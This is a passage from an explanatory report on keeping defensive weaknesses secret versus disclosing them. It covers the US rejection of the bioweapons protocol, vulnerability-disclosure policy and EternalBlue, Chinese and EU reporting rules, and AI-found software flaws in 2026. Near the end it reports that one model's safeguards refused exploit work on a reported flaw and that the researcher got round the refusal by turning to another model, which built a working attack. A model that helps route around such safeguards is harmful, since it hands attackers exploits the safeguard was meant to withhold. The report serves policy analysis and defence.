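Supporters of the protocol thought his reasoning was poor. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Kenyon, 2001) judged that the draft would effectively strengthen the convention. Mahley had presented his concerns to a House subcommittee two weeks before the refusal, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). At the same hearing James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, acknowledged the protocol's flaws but said that "our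 interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it.

Mahley's argument about random selection works well against routine visits but less well against challenge investigations, because a government with intelligence about a particular site could have asked inspectors to go there. Mahley himself wanted inspectors to be able to examine disease outbreaks and complained that some countries were trying to restrict this. The protocol would probably not have uncovered a small weapons program that nobody suspected, but its supporters could reply that making cheating harder was still worthwhile.

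The claims that inspectors would find out too little and too much are compatible, because an honest country would declare its laboratories and open them to visitors, while a cheat would do its weapons work somewhere else. Under Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, more openness would have exposed the honest country without making the cheat much easier to catch.

### The secret projects

Six weeks after the refusal, on September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed that the United States had been doing secret research on biological weapons for several years. According to *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the research "mimicked the major steps a state or terrorist would take" to build an arsenal. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) describes three projects. The last column of the table adds what an attacker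 might have learned from the results.

| Project | What officials wanted to find out | What the results might have told an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A small Pentagon production plant in Nevada, which used commercially available parts and made only harmless substitutes for germs | How easily others could build one, and whether telltale signs would give it away | Whether the United States could find such a plant |
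| A CIA model of a Soviet-designed biological bomb, without a fuse | How well it would spread its contents | Whether the design was worth copying |
| A Pentagon plan to produce a modified strain of anthrax that Russia had reportedly developed | Whether the American vaccine worked against it | Whether the vaccine had a gap |

The Pentagon had asked Russia for the anthrax strain but had not received it. Clarke said the department had not yet produced its own and would not start until it had finished legal reviews and briefed Congress.

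A defender had good reason to ask these questions and to keep the answers secret. But a country that wanted biological weapons might also build a production plant and test a bomb. RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House said the work was purely defensive and complied with international agreements. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the convention a "gross misrepresentation".

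The revelations worried some of America's allies. A European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it much easier to pass off their own work as legitimate biodefense, and that Washington would have been the first to object if it had seen such work elsewhere. But European governments said nothing publicly. The Acronym Institute (2001) lists a September 5 Associated Press headline about Russian worries over the anthrax plan, but the attacks of September 11 soon drew attention away. This is limited evidence that the secrecy damaged confidence. The official's concern about precedent is still persuasive, because a government with a real weapons program could now cite the American example.

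### Was secrecy the reason?

A reporter asked Clarke whether the United States had rejected the protocol to keep these projects secret. She replied, "Absolutely not," but also said the protocol's foremost problem was that "it would make it very hard to do biodefense." The Times of London reported that the secret work was one suspected reason for the refusal, since joining would have meant revealing whether and where the United States was doing defensive germ research.

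The fear of exposure was probably genuine, and it may have been the Pentagon's main objection, but it does not fully explain the refusal. If Mahley was right that inspections could not catch cheats, the United States had little reason to accept even a small risk to its secrets. If secrecy had been the only problem, Washington could have asked for stronger protection for biodefense sites. The draft already included some of the protections it had demanded, yet Mahley said no change could make the protocol achieve its aims. He may have stressed detection because that objection was easier to defend in public than a wish to keep inspectors out of American laboratories.

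The government was also hiding some things that would embarrass it but not help an attacker. A model bomb, for example, could make the United States look like it was cheating even if it revealed nothing about American defenses.

A narrower disclosure could have worked, at least for the Nevada plant. The government could have announced that the plant existed, explained its purpose and let visitors confirm that it made only harmless material, while keeping secret whether anyone could detect it from outside. Attackers would have learned little, since the parts were already on sale. Other governments would have heard about the plant from Washington instead of from a newspaper.

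### What countries declare

Members of the convention already had a way to make such announcements. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to lower suspicion. One of the six forms now in use asks, among other things, whether a country has a biodefense program and, if so, about its aims, funding, research and facilities.

A country's answers on the form can provide clues about which diseases it cannot detect or treat, even though the form does not ask for a list of them. A large increase in research on one disease may suggest that protection against it is poor, just as extra guards could reveal the weaker power plant in Powell's model.

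A record 113 countries submitted declarations in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The convention had 189 members by 2025. Probably fewer than 113 countries described a biodefense program, because countries may submit only some of the forms or mark a form "nothing to declare".

Most declarations are not public. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) found that only 31 of the 104 submitted in 2023 were public. An official briefing in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) reported that governments had chosen to publish about 35 percent of the 102 received in 2025 by mid-August. All members of the convention, including rivals such as the United States, Russia and China, can read even the restricted declarations. Restricting a declaration therefore keeps it from terrorists and from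 independent researchers who might check it, but not from those rivals.

Those rivals may not read the declarations anyway. The briefing also covered a survey of about 60 participants at a workshop for the officials who handle them. Twenty-nine percent never looked at other countries' declarations, another 30 percent hardly did, and only 7 percent read them regularly.

The declarations also leave a lot out. Some of the 53 experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed said that important research can take place in laboratories below the highest safety level, which the forms may not cover. Universities and companies now do work that once required a large government program, and many of their laboratories do not appear on the forms either. Countries disagree about what counts as biodefense. No international body checks the answers, so a government that wanted to hide another Nevada plant could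 leave it out.

### The AI proposal and the talks in 2026

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was unexpected because the United States had resisted verification proposals since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

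The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the administration did not publish a plan for the system. In December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told diplomats in Geneva that AI might eventually support verification, but the uses he listed were more modest, such as helping governments fill in their declarations and flagging potentially dangerous research. The American speakers sidestepped questions about how to ensure that AI verification worked and kept countries' trust.

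The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to, but could help them compare and interpret information. For example, software might compare a country's declarations with scientific publications and identify a laboratory the country had left out. The same software might reveal which diseases the country was poorly prepared for, so members would have good reason to care who controlled it and who saw the results.

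A working group that the members set up in 2022 has been trying to agree on ways to strengthen the convention. By the end of August 2026 it had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That does not mean inspections are close, since on verification the draft proposes another working group to develop possible measures. Even so, the United States raised questions in August about references to "legally binding" arrangements. The hardest dispute that month was over trade restrictions, not biodefense secrets, but those secrets may become a bigger obstacle if negotiators ever start deciding which laboratories inspectors can enter.

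The working group's last planned session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The members are due to consider the group's recommendations at a review conference in 2027. The group's chair has warned that if that conference only starts another process, countries may have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to put any results into effect.

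## Software flaws: publishing, telling the maker or keeping secret

A software company can often fix a weakness much faster than a country can develop a new vaccine, and it can send the fix, called a patch, to millions of computers overnight. This is the main reason security researchers publish weaknesses that an army would hide, though they usually give the maker time to fix them first.

Researchers often justify this openness with Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. A cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Designers should rely on the key's secrecy because the key is easier to change than the design. The key is only a short string of characters, so its owners can quickly replace it if a spy steals it, whereas a new design may mean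 new equipment for everyone.

Many physical defenses have no such part. If an enemy learns which way a radar faces or how many interceptors a base holds, the defender cannot change either in minutes. The principle also assumes that the design is sound. If a program has a flaw that lets attackers in without a password, keeping the password secret will not keep them out. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to publish a strong cipher, but it does not settle whether anyone should publish an unrepaired flaw.

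### When disclosure helps the defender

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, wanted to know why programmers say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". He concluded that both could be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the 2004 article in which he made this argument. The examples in this table illustrate his four combinations of these two effects.

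| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publishing a cipher so that experts can test it | Information sharing: warning thousands of companies about a flaw they must fix |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: repeating what everyone can look up | Military: revealing where a base has set its traps |

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire, breaks the attackers' side into three factors, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first is whether attackers can come back, since the pit works well against someone who comes down the path once but badly against someone who can return. The second is whether they learn from an attempt. They can see a collapsed pit, but they may never notice a hidden camera. The third is whether they can tell others, as an attacker who finds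 the pit may be able to do. If attackers can return, learn and talk to one another, the defender soon loses the benefit of surprise.

Hiding defenses does little to protect popular software, because attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they find. Suppose a program has twelve possible ways in, and eleven are booby-trapped to freeze it permanently. An intruder with one copy and one chance has an 11 in 12 chance of failing. But a hacker with a dozen copies can keep trying until one path works, which will take six or seven attempts on average, and then tell everyone else which one it is.

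For defenders, Swire asks whether openness will improve the design and whether it will get the repair to the people who need it. A general can order a base to move its traps without telling the enemy, but a software company has to reach millions of strangers, some of whom will be attackers. Even if only approved technicians knew about a flaw in a popular email program, thousands of people would have to keep the secret.

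Secrecy can still work for some computer systems. Attackers learn little about hidden surveillance, for example, and a defender can change passwords or the arrangement of a network often enough to make old knowledge useless. In an exchange in *Re* (Aitel, 2004), the security specialist Dave Aitel objected that a hacker can run any program as often as necessary, and Swire replied that this is not true of software running on somebody else's machine.

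Swire gives a large air-defense network with several control centers as an example of a system that benefits from secrecy. An attacker can probe one part of it but cannot rehearse the whole attack, so they may not discover until the war begins which centers have to fail together for the network to fail. Disclosure would remove that uncertainty, and the defender could not fix the weakness by sending out a patch. Outside experts might suggest a better design, but building it could take years.

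### Telling the maker first

Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. It usually works like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and sends the maker a private report, often with "proof of concept" code that demonstrates it. If several companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator may contact them all.
2. The maker reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and agrees on a date with the finder.
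3. Engineers write a patch and check that it does not break anything else.
4. The maker releases the patch with a short notice telling users what to update.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes some weeks later so that users have time to install the patch.

If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes when the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a standard deadline of 90 days. CERT/CC, an American coordination center, has traditionally allowed 45 days.

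A deadline helps by leaving less time for someone else to find the flaw before it is repaired. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it each day. If the maker takes 300 days to repair it, the chance that an attacker finds it first is about 26 percent. If a deadline cuts the repair time to 90 days, the chance falls to about 9 percent. A deadline that the maker cannot meet increases the risk, because publication then reveals the flaw to every attacker before there is a patch.

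There is reasonable evidence that the threat of publication speeds repairs. Ashish Arora and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), found that once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This drop is weaker evidence, since companies were also improving their security for other reasons.

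Publication also brings more attacks. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), examined records from 11 million computers and found that attackers had used certain flaws for an average of 312 days before anyone published them. After publication, attacks increased by as much as 100,000 times. So secrecy had limited the number of victims without protecting the first ones.

Attacks increase gradually after a flaw is disclosed. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an earlier study which found that the total number of attacks grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure, so a flaw with 100 recorded attacks after one month would have about 200 after four. Many attackers are also slow to take up new flaws. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams used data on two million attack signatures to test the idea that writing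 attack code takes a lot of work. As they predicted, mass attackers mostly kept to easy flaws and tended to use only one for each version of a program. This gives defenders some time to install patches, although they can rely on that time less now that AI tools can find flaws and write attack code.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. A maker that releases a patch therefore protects the users who install it, but may also show attackers how to target those who don't.

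Announcing that a flaw exists, without describing it, can put some of the pressure of publication on the maker at less risk. Project Zero began a trial of this in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announced which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Users could see that a repair was due, while attackers learned only that a complicated program had another bug, which they would have assumed anyway.

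### Flaws that governments keep

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw may not want anyone to repair it, because a flaw unknown to the software's maker, called a zero-day, can let the agency into a foreign ministry's computers. But the agency's own country probably uses the same software, so keeping the flaw secret also leaves its citizens exposed. Missile defense does not present this problem in the same way, because the United States and Russia do not share radar equipment.

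American agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. An agency sends a newly found flaw to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. Other agencies can object to what the finder wants to do, and a board that includes civilian departments such as Commerce settles disputes. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must review the decision every year.

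The White House charter lists four groups of interests for officials to weigh. The first is defensive and includes how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to learn of the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second covers how useful the flaw is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether something else would serve the same purpose. The third and fourth are the effects on relations with companies and with other countries. The charter does not give these interests numerical weights, so two careful boards could reach opposite decisions on the same flaw.

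There is also a significant exception for agreements with foreign governments or private partners, which can limit what the United States may disclose. An agency could therefore buy access to a flaw on terms that keep it out of the ordinary process.

#### EternalBlue

The government published the charter after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked top-secret NSA attack software, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). One of the leaked tools, EternalBlue, used a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. It could take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. The press reported that the NSA had used the flaw for more than five years.

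The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. In May a program called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. British hospitals had to turn patients away. In June another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue to do even more expensive damage. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

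Many of the victims could have installed Microsoft's patch before the attacks, which weakens the claim that telling Microsoft sooner would have prevented them. Still, five years would have given users much longer to update than two months did. The case also shows that a rival does not need the skill to find a flaw if it can steal one or wait for a thief to publish it.

#### The case for keeping some flaws

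According to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, described the choice as either telling the maker about a flaw or *temporarily* restricting knowledge of it for national security or law enforcement. Defenders of keeping flaws secret argue that agencies need them to follow terrorists, identify foreign hackers and learn what hostile governments intend. Disclosing a flaw can end an operation and show the target how the spies got in. If the United States disclosed all the flaws it knew about, China and Russia would not have to do the same.

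One argument for keeping a supply of software flaws is that they do not last. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, compare them to raspberries, which "go bad fast", because companies keep updating their products. An agency that waited until it needed a flaw might not find one in time.

Much of this argument depends on how often rivals find the same flaw. If they rarely do, keeping it secret does little harm to other users. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of them within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), studied repeated reports of the same bugs in browsers and other popular software and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws had at least two independent finders within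 a year.

The difference matters a good deal for a flaw kept secret as long as EternalBlue was. At a constant rate of 5.7 percent a year, a flaw held for five years has about a 25 percent chance of being rediscovered. At 15 percent a year, the chance is about 56 percent. Both estimates are limited, because the RAND study could not count rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet, and the other study used software that unusually many researchers examine. Both also predate the 2026 surge in flaws found by AI, so the rate today may well be higher.

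When an intelligence agency tells a software maker about a flaw, it gives up a chance to exploit that flaw, which might convince rivals that its intentions are peaceful. But rivals cannot see what the agency has kept. The first public figures, released in 2025, show that the US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it held back. Publishing the number held back would not help anyone break into a computer, since it would not identify the flaws. However, Moscow and Beijing could not check the number and would probably assume it was too low.

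### Reporting flaws to the government

In the American process, the government decides whether to tell companies about flaws, while China and now the European Union require companies to tell the government. China's rules took effect on September 1, 2021. Their stated purpose includes making sure that companies patch flaws promptly and help users protect themselves, according to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports since September 11, 2026. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily before then.

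| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Any flaw, whether or not attackers know about it | Only flaws that attackers are already using |
| Deadline | 48 hours after discovery | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| First recipient | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The national incident-response team where the maker has its main base and, in most cases, the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
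| Other recipients | The police ministry and the national response center, which shares reports with partners | Response teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale |

The difference in the first row matters most. If a company needs 60 days to repair a flaw and reports it to Beijing after two, Chinese officials may know for 58 days about an unrepaired flaw that no attacker has found. A report under the EU rule gives away less because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw. The report is still valuable to every other attacker, particularly because the fuller notice is due long before most patches are ready.

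Cary and Del Rosso traced where the Chinese reports go. The response center's partners include a contractor for the Chinese military and the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says the ministry uses submitted flaws in its spying. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso sensibly warn that less than a year of data cannot establish a trend.

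Cary and Del Rosso also count 151 security companies that together supply the ministry's own database with at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Chat records leaked from a Chinese security company suggest that a national hacking contest supplied flaws to the police as well. The researcher Winnona DeSombre Bernsen calls the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The 2021 rules extended this collection to flaws that companies found in their own products or heard about from researchers.

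Chinese regulators enforced the rules in December 2021, when they suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not told them about a flaw in Log4j, software that programs around the world use to record their activity. One of Alibaba's engineers had reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires.

Parts of the Chinese rules closely resemble coordinated disclosure. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they have arranged it with the maker and the ministry, and they may not release proof-of-concept code. These limits protect users everywhere, but they also mean fewer people outside the government know about a flaw while it can still be exploited. A foreign government cannot tell from the text of the rules whether Chinese officials want reports for defense or attack, and those officials could easily use the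 same report for both.

#### A store worth robbing

Any central collection of unrepaired flaws will attract spies, because breaking into it once could save them years of work. The theft of the NSA's tools shows that even a secretive agency may fail to protect them. In October 2023, several dozen security specialists raised this objection to the draft EU law in an open letter. They feared that many government agencies would have live information about unpatched software, and asked for an explicit ban on using that information for intelligence or attack.

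A simple calculation supports their worry about the number of teams receiving reports. If reports go to 27 national teams and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 24 percent.

The EU's main safeguard is to collect less information about flaws. Companies do not have to report flaws that nobody is exploiting. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a maker's first warning need only state that it has a reportable problem and name the member states where the product is available. The maker must also inform affected users, but does not have to announce the flaw to the public.

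The team that receives a report can also delay passing it on, but the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* allows this only in exceptional circumstances and for good security reasons. In particularly exceptional circumstances, even ENISA may not get the full report at once. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the reporting platform has its own measures to protect confidentiality. These safeguards make a theft less damaging, but teams still normally share reports without delay. It might have been safer to give other countries only the product's name until a patch or workaround was ready, unless they needed the details to stop an attack.

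### Microsoft's early warnings

Companies face the same choice about whom to tell. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft's products, so they can block attacks on their customers before the customers finish installing patches. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), they used to receive information at least 24 hours before the public did.

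Microsoft had suspected leaks for years. In 2012 it accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and exposing a serious Windows flaw. In 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign. In 2025 hackers used flaws in its SharePoint software to break into more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the one that maintains American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers and investigated whether details of the flaws had leaked from the program.

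In July 2025 Microsoft cut back what it gives members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Instead of proof-of-concept code, these members now get a general written description, and only when the patch comes out. Cary called this a "fantastic change", because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives. Microsoft has not said that the program leaked the SharePoint flaws, and a spokesman mentioned "multiple working theories", so the case for the change depends more on Chinese law and the earlier incidents than on that attack.

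The new arrangement is an example of narrower disclosure. From a description, a security company can learn roughly what to look for, without the working code that would show an attacker exactly how to get in. The drawback is that Chinese hospitals and businesses that use Windows will now get protection later. A European security company that received a warning about Windows would not have to report it, because the EU duty in force since September 2026 applies to makers and flaws in their own products, although Microsoft's criterion, read literally, might seem to cover companies in the EU too.

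Microsoft also confirmed that it had closed its "transparency centers" in China, where officials could read its source code, the text from which its programs are built. It had offered the Chinese government access since at least 2003 to show that Windows contained no backdoors, or hidden ways in, for foreign spies. Nobody had visited a center in China since 2019. Reviewers could have searched the code for flaws as well as backdoors, but finding none would have reassured them only about the version they read. They would still have needed to confirm that the Windows running on Chinese computers was built from the same code, and to repeat the check after every update.

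## AI-found software flaws in 2026

Coordinated disclosure depends on a flaw staying private while the software's maker repairs it. In 2026 AI systems began to find flaws faster than people could repair them, and separate searches became more likely to turn up the same flaw. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to more than 85 percent in 2026.

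### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers could have used it as easily as defenders, so the company gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing. The program began with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organizations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco search their own products and fix the flaws they find. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports flaws to its maintainers.

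Anthropic normally keeps details of the flaws private until maintainers have had time to fix them, which makes its claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company was just saying "trust us".

In May, Anthropic started a public ledger that partly deals with this problem. It lists a hash of each report, which is a short code calculated from the report's text. Changing one letter of the report would change the code completely, and nobody can work backward from the code to the report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how the entries open up in stages.

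| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer hears of the flaw | The hash and a date |
| After Anthropic has sent the report | Also its status, how serious it is and when Anthropic found it |
| After the disclosure deadline | Also the project, the type of flaw and usually the report itself |

Once a report is published, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact report by the time the hash appeared. Before publication, outsiders cannot tell whether an entry describes a real flaw, and if Anthropic withdraws the entry before then, they never find out. Schneier's complaint also still applies to Anthropic's largest number, the 37,966 possible flaws it had in November, of which only 7,349 had entries in the ledger.

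### What the ledger counts

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger as it stood on November 2. His breakdown appears in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
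| Withdrawn | 419 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calls the low number of fixes, 217, "a staggering failure". But that figure undercounts the repairs. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, found that the 217 include only the patched flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain Garrity's sharp tone.

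Even 629 is a poor record, at about 12 percent. In May, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied from the same page, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6 percent. The share had doubled by November, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. (The comparison is rough, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.)

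The figures 217 and 629 don't measure how many users have installed the patches. They also exclude flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, and those fixes could be a large part of the program's benefit.

Anthropic also reports that 94.2 percent of the findings that outside security firms had reviewed were real. The firms had reviewed 6,376, about a sixth of the total, and the real ones include bugs that were already known or that maintainers don't plan to fix. By contrast, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, judged that 19 of the 34 Anthropic reports he had analyzed were not security flaws, and confirmed six as minor.

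### 100,000 flaws, and the 1.4 percent that attackers use

The year's best-known figure comes from the CVE catalog, a public list that gives each known software flaw a number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 on November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck post of November 9 had used 93,450. The total varies by tracker and date, but each count is about double the previous year's.

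Each catalog entry is a record that someone filed, so the total can rise without software getting worse. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organizations clearing their backlogs and open-source projects getting sustained attention for the first time. More organizations can also issue CVE numbers now, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI is behind "a majority" of the increase. This is plausible but hard to check, because many finders presumably don't say what tools they used. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified only 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, while its other figures imply that the catalog grew by about 35,000 in the first half of 2026.

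The 1.4 percent comes from the same report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of 2026 and divided that by the number of flaws published in the same period. The result is not the share of this year's flaws that attackers have used, because the 495 include flaws published years earlier, and attackers may not use many of this year's flaws until later. VulnCheck also cannot count attacks that nobody noticed. Zero Day Clock refuses to divide one count by the other, partly because more organizations now issue CVE numbers, which has raised only the number of published flaws.

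The number of exploited flaws also grew while the percentage stayed steady. By mid-November, VulnCheck's count for the year had reached 1,363, still about 1.4 percent. If VulnCheck counted the same way all year, attackers began exploiting flaws more than twice as fast after June as before. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found a smaller rise using a US government list of exploited flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to that list rose 37 percent while published flaws rose 105 percent.

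So far, most of the newly found flaws have not led to known attacks. Attackers do not seem especially drawn to flaws found by AI either, since VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3 percent.

### When a hint is enough

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had to fix a flaw in a library that OCaml programs use for web traffic. Someone had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable model, and the report reached him privately through the trading firm Jane Street. He describes what happened next in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026).

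Before studying the proposed patch in detail, he pointed his own AI agent at the affected code and told it roughly what kind of problem to look for. Claude Fable refused because its safeguards block such work for users outside Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, complied and found several related flaws. His agent then built an attack that worked against a test server on his own machine in under a minute.

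Madhavapeddy then posted a proposed fix publicly for other programmers to review. Such a review usually lasts several days, and he would have expected to release the fix within two weeks. About ten minutes after he posted it, his website began receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code changes, and that the rumor of a flaw was now enough for an attacker to find it.

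The requests to his website are weak evidence for the second conclusion. A proposed fix shows which lines of code were wrong, so whoever sent the requests had much more information than a rumor would provide. Automated scanners also constantly try common attacks on websites, so the timing might have been a coincidence, though his explanation seems more likely. His own experiment is closer to a test of a rumor, but he knew the software well and told the agent which code to search.

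He cites a controlled experiment from 2024, in which Fang and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model, attack 15 known flaws. The agent succeeded with 13 of them (87 percent) when it had the catalog description of each flaw, and with one (7 percent) when it did not. The sample is small, and a catalog description usually reveals more than a rumor would. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of 2026, so we can't infer from the experiment how small a hint would be enough now.

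Attackers now quickly use published descriptions of flaws. Madhavapeddy mentions a flaw in the programming tool marimo that someone tried to exploit nine hours after the public warning, although nobody had published attack code. A skilled person might have done that without AI.

A vague warning about a flaw protects users only if it takes attackers a long time to find the details it leaves out. In a hypothetical example, a warning narrows a flaw down to 50 places in a program. An expert who takes a day to check each place will need about 25 days on average, and a patch may be available by then, while an AI agent that takes ten minutes per place will need about four hours.

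This weakens some of the compromises that software companies have relied on. The general descriptions of flaws that Microsoft now sends to some security companies protect its customers less if a model can turn them back into working attack code, although Microsoft waits until the patch is out before sending them. Project Zero's practice of announcing which product has an unrepaired flaw is probably still safe for something as large as Windows, but riskier for a small library that an agent can search in an afternoon. Anthropic's ledger gives attackers less information, since it hides even the project's name.

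### Defenders can search too

Software makers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before anyone else knows they exist. Engineers at Mozilla built a system that found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release of Firefox (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*). Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). In July, a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

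Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would favor defenders in the long run, because attackers can't use flaws that defenders have repaired. But programmers keep writing new code, and a better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

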